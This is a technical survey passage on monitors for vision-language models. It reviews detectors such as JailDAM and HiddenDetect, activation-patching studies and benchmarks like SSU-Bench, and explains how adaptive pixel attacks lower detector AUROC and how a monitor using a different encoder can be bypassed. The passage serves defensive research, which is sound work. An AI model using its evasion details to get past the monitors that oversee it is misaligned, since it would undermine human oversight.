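Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on 528 attacks from three benchmarks and 218 benign inputs. Its overall AUROC was 0.955, higher than the detectors they tested that read the language model's hidden states. It scored 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.961 on FigStep and 0.947 on JailBreakV-28K. Without memory updates, the three scores were 0.904, 0.838 and 0.853. In the experiment that tested the updates, however, the JailBreakV-28K score with updates was only 0.873, not 0.947, so it's unclear how much they help on that benchmark.

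These scores are encouraging, but they don't show that JailDAM can read text in images. All the benign inputs came from MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, and the attacks came from other collections, so a detector could do well partly by detecting differences in how the two sources look. MM-Vet includes some questions about text in images, but a stricter test would pair each page containing a dangerous request with a page in the same layout containing a harmless one. JailDAM also receives the user's request, so the scores don't show how much of the evidence came from the image. With 218 benign inputs, a single false alarm is a false positive rate of 0.46 percent, so this test is too small to measure the very low rates that a large service needs.

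CLIP's patch vectors contain some of the wording in an image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 42.9 percent of the questions on TextVQA, a test about text in photographs. But its language model did much of the work of turning the patch vectors into words and interpreting those words. A small monitor on the encoder would have to learn to do some of this from its own training data.

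JailDAM runs its own copy of CLIP, so it can guard a model whose internals are secret. Nian and colleagues used it in front of GPT-4o mini. In this setup, the monitor and the system it protects use different encoders. The difference hardly matters for legible text, which any good encoder should register, but an attacker could tune pixel changes to affect the system's encoder while barely affecting CLIP.

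### Planted instructions and combined hazards

None of these detectors was tested on planted instructions, and there is little reason to expect them to work well on such images, because the encoder receives no information about who wrote the text or what the user asked for. A monitor could flag every image that contains text addressed to a reader, but it would also flag many ordinary screenshots, because buttons, forms and emails often contain instructions. At most, it could reasonably select images for a slower check that also has access to the user's task.

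A monitor that reads only the image may do no better than chance on combined hazards, as in the blood sugar example. JailDAM avoids this limit in principle because its autoencoder receives information about both the image and the request. The autoencoder would still need to learn when two ordinary inputs make an unusual pair, and JailDAM's reported tests don't measure this ability separately.

### Small changes to pixels

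Detectors on CLIP's output score highest on images with altered pixels, provided the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) starts from 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP measures how similar the image is to each prompt. An attack that makes CLIP mistake a ship for a truck may also change the image's similarity to unrelated prompts.

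The detector condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers. Of these, 28 are the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum for each of the seven groups of prompts. Most of the others measure whether the similarities are close for related prompts, how far they are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network then turns the 43 numbers into one score.

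Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five attacks on three CLIP-style encoders and three image datasets. Detectors trained separately for each attack had AUROCs from 0.910 to nearly 1. Detectors trained only on the PGD attack scored from 0.901 to 0.998 on the other four, so they had learned more than features specific to PGD.

In the next test, the attacks also optimize against the detector. The table compares results for ViT-B/16 encoders. PGD changes the pixels in small steps within a fixed limit, CW looks for a small change that causes a confident mistake, and Flow bends the image slightly.

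| Images | Attack | AUROC, detector ignored | AUROC, detector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10 | CW | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| STL-10 | Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

The average fell from 0.995 to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.986 to 0.838 on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between encoder vectors did worse under attacks aimed at them, averaging between 0.648 and 0.752.

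Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found even larger drops. Against attackers who knew the method but not which clean images it would use for comparison, the nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC on a CLIP encoder fell from 1.00 to 0.61 on Flickr30k. Another of their detectors estimates how complex the region around an image's vector is at several layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.32 on the same images, but only to 0.84 on the COCO collection. An AUROC of 0.61 is too close to chance to be much use, although they call the approach robust to such attacks. An attack that must also evade a detector may fool the model less often, so AUROC alone doesn't measure how much protection remains.

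Even without an adaptive attacker, the false positive rate is a problem. The response-profile detector caught 92.9 percent of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5 percent. At that rate, a service that receives a million images a day would get about 50,000 false alarms daily. The detector is also slow for its small network size, because testing an image's stability requires three more passes through the encoder. The full version took about 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100 processor, compared with 13 for a version without those passes and 6 for a nearest-neighbor detector.

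In both papers, the attackers tried to change CLIP-style matching of images and text, so their target was close to what the detectors read. Neither paper shows how well the same detectors would catch an image optimized to make LLaVA write a particular answer.

### Which encoder layer to read

A small, preliminary experiment with linear probes suggests that some attacks become visible only late in the encoder. The researchers trained probes for simple concepts at each layer of a CLIP-based classifier of fruits and vegetables, then altered a photograph of a lemon until the classifier labeled it a tomato. At the last of the 12 layers, the probe for "sphere" gradually switched on and the probe for "ovaloid" switched off. At the first and seventh layers, the "sphere" probe didn't change. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the probe for "yellow" stayed the same throughout.

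A monitor that reads only an early layer could therefore miss such an attack, while one that compares early and late layers might detect that they represent different image content. The experiment covered only a few images, and the attack targeted the classifier's final answer, which makes changes in late layers more likely. The method also needs labels for every concept in advance. In LLaVA, the connector receives the second-to-last layer, so a change that appears only in the last layer would not reach the language model.

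In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful written requests with safe images, and passed its language model patch vectors from encoder layers other than the usual one. On one set of requests, an average of 75.4 percent of answers were harmful with layers 1 to 8, 70.0 percent with layers 9 to 16, and 48.5 percent with layers 17 to 24. With the usual layer, LLaVA refused the example requests shown in the paper.

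Of the two explanations Bachu and colleagues give for this, the one that fits better is that the language model received visual tokens unlike those in its training, and its refusals did not carry over to them. These tokens were also less informative, with accuracy on ordinary questions about images at 24.8 percent using the early layers and 74.1 percent using the late ones. Further safety training on tokens from the unusual layers cut harmful answers from 64.6 to 38.0 percent on average. The other explanation is that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers, but the images were safe and the harm was in the text, so the encoder had no harmful content to represent.

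This result shows that changing the encoder layer, perhaps to save computation, can weaken refusals even when the image is harmless, in which case a monitor that looks for hostile images would have nothing to detect. It doesn't show which layer is best for a probe, because the experiment didn't test detection. To detect attacks on the language model's answer, the safest starting point is the layer the connector receives, with all its patch vectors. The last layer's summary is easier to use for detecting harmful pictures. A developer can read both, since the encoder produces them in one pass.

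### Making the encoder harder to fool

Developers can also reduce the damage from pixel changes by using a robust encoder, one trained on such changes. Many robust encoders are fine-tuned versions of CLIP that developers can swap into an existing system. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), for example, tests its encoders by putting them into LLaVA. Some methods keep the new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's so that the rest of the system still works, but Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained on a very large scale on altered images and their captions.

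The next table shows the results with each encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, on clean images and under a strong attack that uses full knowledge of the model. The attack could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The caption score measures how closely the model's captions match captions written by people.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
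|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, fine-tuned from CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Training only the later parts on attacked images did not make up for a fragile encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left performance under the strong attack at zero. Malik and colleagues also report that their robust models wrote less toxic text when attackers paired altered images with harmful requests.

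Making an encoder robust can weaken it in ways that matter for other kinds of hostile input. With FARE, accuracy on clean TextVQA images fell from 42.9 to 31.0 percent, so the system was worse at reading text, and a monitor on the same encoder might be too. With AdvXLCLIP-L, accuracy fell less, to 39.0 percent. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests on difficult natural images.

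A robust encoder may also weaken some detectors. In ordinary CLIP, Malik and colleagues found that random noise moves the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector relies on a similar difference. Adding the stability measurements to the statistics on prompt groups raised its detection rate from 74.1 to 88.3 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate. In the robust model, noise moved attacked and clean images by similar amounts, so a stability test would have a much smaller difference to detect. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L still lost more than half its caption score under the strong attack, so attacks can harm a system with a robust encoder without causing the instability that makes them detectable in ordinary CLIP.

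## What does the connector lose, and can a monitor sit there?

In the common design, the language model receives all its image information through the connector, so a monitor on the connector's output reads the same visual tokens as the language model. A monitor on the encoder might read a vector that the language model never receives, such as CLIP's pooled embedding, or raise an alarm about a detail that the connector then drops. A monitor in either place can stop an image before the language model starts. If a design has a second route for image information, such as the extra visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, the monitor has to read both routes.

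The connector may discard evidence of hostility, or rearrange it so that a small monitor can't detect it. If the connector is linear and has full column rank, the best linear probe does equally well on its input and its output. But LLaVA's connector is an MLP and some other connectors merge tokens, so researchers have to measure the loss.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Li and colleagues, in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured the loss in three vision-language models in two ways. The first asks whether images that are close together before the connector are still close together after it. For each image x, they averaged its encoder vectors into one vector and found the k nearest images in a collection. They did the same with the averaged visual tokens and computed

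R(x, k) = (number of neighbors in both lists) / k

R is the fraction of an image's nearest neighbors that stay the same, so if two of three do, R is 0.67. On three collections of photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of the neighbors. The highest figure was 61.6 percent, for LLaVA at k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90 percent. Averaging the vectors doesn't explain LLaVA's loss, since comparing all 576 vectors still gave an overlap of only 47 to 49 percent.

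The second method tries to undo the connector. Li and colleagues trained a network f to rebuild each encoder vector h from the visual tokens, reducing the squared error

‖h − f(C(h))‖²

where C is the connector. For connectors that merge tokens, f receives all of the image's visual tokens at once. The training images were ordinary photographs from the COCO collection.

They also tested image search on photographs of 200 bird species. The search column below gives the share of searches whose five nearest images included the same species, first with encoder vectors and then with visual tokens.

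| Model | Encoder output | Connector output | Neighbors kept, birds | Search success | Rebuilding error, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 40% | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 39% | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 8% | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 |

Li and colleagues write that search success fell by 41.4 percent for LLaVA, but the figures in their table amount to a fall of 21 percent.

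### Rearranged or lost?

A connector can change an image's nearest neighbors without losing information. Suppose three images have the encoder vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbor is B. A connector that multiplies the first number by 10 moves B to (10, 0), and A's nearest neighbor becomes C. Dividing the first number by 10 restores the original vectors, and a linear probe can compensate by using a smaller weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use "information loss" broadly and that some of what they measure may be a change of geometry.

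Such a change still matters for some monitors. The nearest-neighbor detector that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested on encoders uses only distances, so it could behave very differently before and after a connector. For Qwen2.5-VL, it might even work better after the connector. The model's visual tokens kept few of the encoder's neighbors but more than doubled the success of the bird search. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder together with the other parts, and because the connector merges patches.

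Li and colleagues scaled the vectors using the average and spread of the data, so a rebuilding network that always guesses the average should have an error of about 1. The rebuilding error for Qwen2.5-VL was 1.069 on all five collections they tested. Either the connector erased nearly everything, which is hard to believe of a model that answers questions about images, or the rebuilding network failed to learn. They say their experiments can't separate these two causes.

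A low error shows that information survived the connector, but a high error may only show that the network f was hard to train. The network was a small MLP for LLaVA and a large transformer for the other two models. When a transformer was tried on LLaVA, the error on one collection rose from 0.050 to 0.237, although the connector was the same.

LLaVA's result is therefore the most informative. Its error of 0.087 means that f recovered about 91 percent of the variation in the encoder's vectors, even though the connector had changed about half of each image's neighbors. The connector mostly rearranged the information in ordinary photographs rather than discarding it.

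A feature can be lost completely even when the average error is small. In an idealized case where an encoder vector varies equally in 1,024 independent directions, erasing one of them adds only 1/1,024, or about 0.001, to the error. LLaVA's error would be equivalent to erasing about 89 directions, which could include the one that distinguishes hostile images. A developer who already has a probe v on the encoder can check for this by comparing its score on the original vector, v · h, with its score on the rebuilt one, v · f(C(h)). If the two scores agree on hostile and benign images, the connector has kept the information this probe uses.

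### Loss and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also found that LLaVA and Idefics2 did worse, on average, on images with a high rebuilding error. On COCO, LLaVA's caption score averaged 74.0 for the quarter of images with the highest error and 87.0 for the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2, the scores were 40.8 and 66.1. Across individual images the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of −0.08 and −0.21, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

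They then used VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, with the part containing the answer marked. LLaVA tended to answer wrongly when error was high inside the marked part and correctly when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 tended to answer wrongly when error was high anywhere. In one example, LLaVA had to name the fifth number in a photograph and answered "18" instead of "8". Patches showing the 8 were among the ten that f rebuilt worst.

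These are correlations, so one problem may not cause the other. Small or blurred digits could simply be hard for both the rebuilding network and the language model. The example is still a concern for a monitor that must detect a dangerous request written in an image, because a few badly preserved patches can change the meaning of the text.

### What probes can read after the connector

Reading the visual tokens with a probe is closer to what a monitor does. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) trained linear probes on the averaged connector output of 13 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to identify which of 20 kinds of object or scene an image showed. They used 1,000 image-question pairs and, for this test, swapped the images so that none matched its question.

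The probes were right 74.4 to 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained probes to name the kind of image the question called for. These scored 5.5 to 7.2 percent, as expected, since that image was not there.

This is encouraging for a monitor on the connector. One averaged vector was enough to identify the broad content of most images, and each probe learned from only about 800 examples. The size of the language model made little difference: probes scored 75.3 percent with the smallest model and 78.2 percent with the largest. But Wang and colleagues didn't train matching probes on the encoders, so we can't tell from the remaining errors how much information the connectors lost.

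The irrelevant images also lowered the models' scores by a median of 5.0 percentage points compared with no image, so the language models didn't ignore content unrelated to the question.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues replaced all the visual tokens with random noise of the same length, and accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points. Yet the CKA between visual and text activations inside the language model was often higher with noise than with the real image. They trace this to the language model's weights, which push both kinds of token toward the same few directions. A connector that passed on nothing about the image could therefore still get a high similarity score.

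In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed both sides of a connector. They drew simple diagrams of labeled shapes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them. The model did well on many questions but got the direction of an arrow right only 53.9 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. For all eleven properties tested, linear probes on the connector's output were nearly as accurate as probes on the encoder's last layer. The connector in this model kept what a linear probe could read, so the failures must have another cause.

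For arrows, however, the connector had little information to lose. Probes for relations between shapes were close to chance on these diagrams even at the best position in the encoder, though they did better on more realistic flowcharts. Yoshida and colleagues also report the best-scoring position in each layer, which somewhat overstates how well a monitor would do, because its designers have to choose its positions in advance.

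To test whether the model used what the probes had found, they replaced the visual tokens with an average vector at the positions where a probe beat chance. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. When they did this at the language model's input, accuracy on the shape of a node fell 52.0 points more than in the control, and accuracy on the color of an arrow fell 28.8 points more. For these properties, probes on the connector's output identified tokens that the answer depended on.

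Some of the study's early probes scored almost perfectly by detecting whatever color was in a patch, whether or not it belonged to the right shape. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams without the shape in question. A monitor for weapons or dangerous text could learn a similar shortcut unless its training data includes harmless images with the same features, such as kitchen knives and ordinary printed pages.

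### Failures that might start at the connector

Other studies found a large gap between what the encoder contains and what the model can do, without showing that the connector causes it.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, asked three models about scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. Linear probes recovered each point's position from all three models' encoders with 100 percent accuracy. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply in the language model and did not recover, while in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The third model, Llama 3.2, feeds image vectors into the language model by a different route. Its probe accuracy rose through the language model's layers but never reached the encoder's level.

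Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the problem to the handoff from vision to language. They probed the encoder and the language model but didn't probe the connector separately, so the drop in LLaVA-OneVision could come from the connector or from the language model's processing. The positions might also remain in a nonlinear form that their probes couldn't detect. InternVL3 also passes visual tokens through a connector, but it doesn't show a sharp drop.

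*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The researchers showed models a grid of colored squares and asked for the colors as a table of numbers. They also applied small convolutional probes, which can combine neighboring patches, to the encoder outputs of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B before the connector. The probes identified every square correctly on three-color grids of 32 by 32, while the full models did not get any 9 by 9 grid entirely right.

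The loss therefore occurs at the connector or after it, and some evidence suggests it is in the language model. Accuracy generally fell as the models wrote further right and down the table, which would fit a model losing track of its position in a long answer. On 12 by 12 grids, Qwen3-VL-32B got 62.4 percent of squares right and the 8B version got 35.0 percent, although both have the same kind of encoder. But each model has its own connector, so this comparison doesn't completely rule out the connector. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on grids and the models were not.

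If the language model is at fault, a probe on the visual tokens could still read fine detail that the model fails to report, but if the connector is, the probe has to go on the encoder. The diagram results suggest that the language model is at fault in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the diagrams had only five nodes and were far less dense than the grids.

### Which visual tokens to read

Besides averaging the visual tokens or scoring each one, a monitor could read only a selection. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZOO-Prune*, used the connector to make such a selection for a different purpose, which was to speed up the language model by discarding tokens. They nudged each encoder vector h in m random directions u and measured how far the connector's output moved:

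S = average of ‖C(h + εu) − C(h − εu)‖ / 2ε

where ε is a small step. Tokens with a high S are the ones where a small change in the encoder's output makes the largest difference to the language model's input.

Kim and colleagues chose the connector because running it many times takes little compute. Its token rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the vision encoder's rankings on one dataset and 0.49 on another, based on 50 images each. The connector is therefore a rough substitute for the encoder in this task, but these correlations are no evidence that it ranks tokens better.

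The complete method, which also avoids picking tokens that are too similar, kept 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens and retained 95.2 percent of its average score. Picking dissimilar tokens without using S retained 94.4 percent, so the sensitivity measure added less than one point. S alone did badly with written text. When Kim and colleagues kept 320 of the 2,880 tokens in the newer LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on questions about text in photographs was 47.3 percent with S alone, 53.8 percent with dissimilarity alone, and 61.3 percent with all the tokens. A monitor that read only the most sensitive tokens might therefore miss a written request.

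Pruning also affects what counts as the connector's output. If a system discards some tokens after the connector, the language model never receives them, so a monitor that reads all the tokens may flag something that can no longer do harm. A monitor that reads only the remaining tokens avoids those alarms but won't detect attempts that failed because their tokens were discarded.

Whether to average the tokens depends on what the monitor is for. Yoshida and colleagues found that the color and shape of a node could be read mainly near that node, while counts could be read almost anywhere, even in the blank background. Information about a small weapon is probably local too, so averaging would dilute it. Token order seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy fell by a median of only 0.8 points, although the result might differ on a test that required reading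 long passages.

### Safety modules near the connector

Few published safety systems clearly read the connector's output alone. The closest is the module for LLaVA-type models in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024). It leaves the encoder frozen and adds a second trained projection that extracts more image tokens. It also adds trainable "safety tokens" beside both the original and the new image tokens to show the language model which visual inputs are safe. Classifiers then use the combined features to predict the type and level of danger.

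This shows that developers can put safety components at the language model's input. It doesn't show what a probe on an existing connector would detect, because the module learns its own projection and also takes in the user's text.

The South Korean research institute ETRI built a Visual Guard Module into its models SafeLLaVA and SafeQwen2.5-VL. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a lightweight classifier that sorts harmful images into 20 categories while the model answers the user's question. That description doesn't specify whether the classifier takes its input from the encoder, the connector or the language model, so the module can't count as evidence for putting a monitor at any one of them.

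*ETA* (2024) gives a different reason to examine the connector's output. It argues that visual tokens get past a model's safety training because they can take any value, whereas that training used the fixed vectors of text tokens. Mapping the visual tokens to discrete ones reduced the rate of unsafe answers, which supports the argument. But the mapping also removes detail from the image, so the model may have received less of the hostile content. A monitor trained on the visual tokens themselves would not depend on the language model's safety training.

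### From shapes and colors to hostile images

None of these probing studies labeled images as hostile or benign, and how well their results apply to hostile inputs depends on the kind of input.

The case for monitoring at the connector is strongest for harmful pictures. If a linear probe can use one averaged vector to distinguish 20 kinds of object and scene, a probe for gore or weapons will probably work there too, at least on clear examples. But the accuracy figures don't measure false positive rates, and a probe that is wrong on about a quarter of images in a 20-way test is far from the precision a large service needs.

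The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor at the connector could catch harmful text in images. Yoshida and colleagues found that the connector preserved detail in simple diagrams, but recognizing a dangerous request takes much more than locating a letter or a color. As at the encoder, a small monitor would have to learn to do some of the reading that the language model normally does.

Altered pixels are the least certain case, because all of these measurements used unattacked images. A successful attack must change the connector's output, but the change could lie in directions that ordinary photographs rarely use, and a low rebuilding error on COCO gives no assurance about those. The connector might shrink the change, which would make it harder to detect, or amplify it, which could make the connector a better place for a monitor than the encoder. Computing the sensitivity measure S along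 the directions that real attacks use, instead of random ones, could help show which happens.

For planted instructions and combined hazards, the connector has the same limit as the encoder, because in LLaVA neither receives the request.

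## Where in the language model does danger become readable?

The text positions after the image are the first place in LLaVA where activations can depend on both the image and the request. With 576 visual tokens, a thirty-token request and 32 layers, LLaVA-1.5 computes more than 19,000 residual-stream vectors before it starts its answer. A monitor's designer still has to choose which layer and token position to read, or how to combine several vectors.

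A probe can read information that the model never uses, so researchers also rely on two kinds of intervention, in which they change a running model's activations and measure the effect on its output.

### Patching and knockout

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. Suppose a user asks "Can I cross now?" with a photograph of a green traffic light, and then with the same photograph edited so that the light is red. The researcher saves the activations from the first run, copies one of them into the second run, and lets the later layers continue from there. If the answer moves toward "safe", the copied activation carried information that the answer depends on. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* measures the effect as

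R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the answer "safe". If P is 0.9 with the green light, 0.1 with the red one and 0.7 after patching, the recovery R is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the safe verdict.

Attention knockout tests the route that information takes. Attention is the only part of a language model that moves information between positions. Each position gives a score to every position it can draw on, and the model turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

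weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Knockout sets a chosen score to minus infinity, which makes its weight 0. Blocking the first position here changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. If the answer then gets much worse, it depended on that connection.

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) used knockout on four LLaVA models answering ordinary questions, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. In the lower layers, general information about the image moved into the question's positions. Details of the relevant object followed in the middle layers, and in the higher layers the result moved from the question's positions to the last position. The study used only questions that the models answered correctly, and none of the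 questions concerned safety.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* extends this tracing to combined hazards with its October 2026 benchmark, SSU-Bench. The benchmark has 57 text pairs, each with two requests that share an image and differ in one word. With a photograph of a cliff edge, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. It also has 60 image pairs, each with two images that share a request and differ only in one region, typically under 3 percent of the picture. In one pair, the sweet on a child's saucer becomes a laundry detergent pod. Two annotators checked that every image and every request was harmless on its own.

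Each image pair comes with a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?", which tests whether the model has detected the edited detail. For the safety verdict, the researchers told the models to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if unsafe. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
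| Text pairs correct, of 57 | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Image pairs correct, of 60 | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Perception question correct for both images, of 60 | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard perceived | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Handoff layer, text / image pairs | 45 / 44 of 64 | 19 / 18 of 28 | 26 / 26 of 48 |

The three models together labeled 78 unsafe images "safe", and in 61 of those cases the model answered the perception question correctly. A bias toward answering "Yes" doesn't explain this, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also answered correctly for the safe image, where the right answer was "No". Most of these failures therefore occurred after the model had perceived the hazard.

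### From the image to the text to the final token

The researchers then patched the pairs that each model had judged correctly. For the image pairs, copying only the visual tokens of the edited region in the early layers gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model. Copying the same number of random visual tokens gave at most 0.02.

In later layers this effect faded, and information about the verdict appeared in the activations for the text after the image, where recovery peaked between 0.59 and 0.94. The text was identical in both versions, so its activations could differ only because they included information from the image.

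Patching the final token, the last position before the answer, had almost no effect in the earlier layers. From a certain layer onward, it restored the verdict almost completely, with an average recovery of 0.91 to 0.96. The handoff layer is the first layer where this average exceeds 0.5, and it lay between 54 and 70 percent of the way through each model. In text pairs, the effect shifted from the changed word to the final token, just as it shifted from the edited region in image pairs. The two shifts occurred within one layer of each other.

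Knockout experiments supported this account. Blocking the final token from attending to any visual token preserved at least 92 percent of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while blocking the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens preserved only 24 to 56 percent. Information about the hazard therefore reaches the final token mostly through the text. If that information doesn't reach the text, a monitor on the final token has little to detect.

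The handoff layer also gives a developer a starting point for a new model. It was 69 to 72 percent of the way through the language model in three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and 47 to 54 percent in two sizes of Gemma 3. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B it was layer 26 of 36, which fits Zhou, Zhang and Wang's ostrich experiment on the same model, where patching the final token had its large effect around layer 27.

### One direction for text and image evidence

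Subtracting the average final-token activation of the unsafe versions from that of the safe versions gives a verdict direction. At the handoff layer, the directions from text pairs and image pairs had a cosine of 0.92 in all three models, where 1 means identical. Directions from two random halves of the same set were only about as similar. Adding the image-pair direction to the final token also changed the verdicts on text pairs, and adding the text-pair direction changed the verdicts on image pairs.

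This direction represents more than the word "Yes" or "No". The researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe, then added the original direction to unsafe inputs. The direction still moved the verdict toward "safe" in all 65 pairs tested on Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 on Gemma 3. InternVL3 mostly failed to follow the reversed instruction, so they could not run this test on it.

A shared direction helps developers with few labeled images, because writing pairs of requests is much easier than editing pairs of images. The researchers also replaced the images in the text pairs with captions, so that the whole input was text. The resulting directions had cosines of 0.92 to 0.94 with the originals. This supports reusing a text-trained monitor at the final token, but a cosine compares only directions, so the threshold could still need resetting on images.

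### Why a final-token probe repeats the model's mistakes

A linear probe on the final token predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC above 0.9, starting at the handoff layer or up to seven layers before it. The probe predicted the correct label less well. On image pairs, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.84, 0.77 and 0.77 for the three models, in the order of the table. A developer would have done about as well by asking the models, since the probabilities they gave to "safe" had AUROCs of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.79.

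To trace evidence of the hazard through the model, the researchers examined 59 image pairs in which a model perceived the hazard but judged both images safe. For each group of positions, they measured how far the activations moved between the safe and unsafe versions, along the direction typical of correctly judged pairs. Activations at the edited region moved as far as in correctly judged pairs, but those in the text after the image moved only 9 to 20 percent as far. When the same models answered the perception question about the same images, the activations in the text moved 75 to 85 percent as far.

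The image detail was therefore available, and the text positions used it when the question was about that detail. Under the safety instruction, they attended less to the edited region and mostly failed to pick up the detail. Moving a probe from the final token to the earlier text would not help much in these cases, because the signal is already weak there.

To strengthen the weak step, the researchers found the 10 percent of visual tokens that would push the text most toward "unsafe" and multiplied the attention weights from the text to those tokens by 32. This recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards but raised false alarms on 15 of the 142 images that the models had correctly judged safe. Moving the decision threshold instead recovered 18 hazards with 12 new false alarms. A developer could run the repaired version as a separate safety check and leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged,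 but it would flag roughly another tenth of safe images, which is far too many for a large service.

SSU-Bench has only 117 pairs, and the patching results for image pairs rest on 15 to 28 pairs per model. But the main patterns reappeared on 46 new text pairs, in the newer Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer models, and on MSSBench, an outside benchmark of 600 pairs. On MSSBench, the SSU-Bench direction predicted the three main models' verdicts with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

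A larger gap is that all these verdicts are yes-or-no answers to an explicit safety instruction, which an ordinary assistant doesn't receive. The researchers also let the models answer the requests normally while pushing their activations toward "unsafe". The share of answers containing a warning rose from 42–53 percent to 60–82 percent. The direction therefore affects answers in normal conversation too, but the researchers didn't test how well a probe detects hazards there. The pairs also cover only everyday dangers, not jailbreaks or pixel attacks.

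### HiddenDetect and the vocabulary of refusal

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also reads the final token, but looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. The detector needs no training, only a few example prompts.

Jiang and colleagues started from a list of tokens common in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". They collected frequent ones from the model's replies to harmful prompts with images, then added others that ranked among the top five candidates for the next token at some layer. The refusal vector r has one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary, with 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others.

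At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the final token's activation and applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to score possible next tokens. This gives a vector of token scores, h, for that layer. The refusal signal F is the cosine between h and r:

F = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "cake", r = (1, 1, 0, 0). A layer with token scores (3, 1, 0, 0) has F = 4 / (3.16 × 1.41) ≈ 0.89. A layer with scores (1, 1, 3, 1) has F = 2 / (3.46 × 1.41) ≈ 0.41, because "sure" has the highest score.

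To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe examples and subtracted the average F of the safe ones from that of the unsafe ones. They kept the range of layers where this difference exceeded its value at the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect scores a new input by the area under its F curve across that range and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

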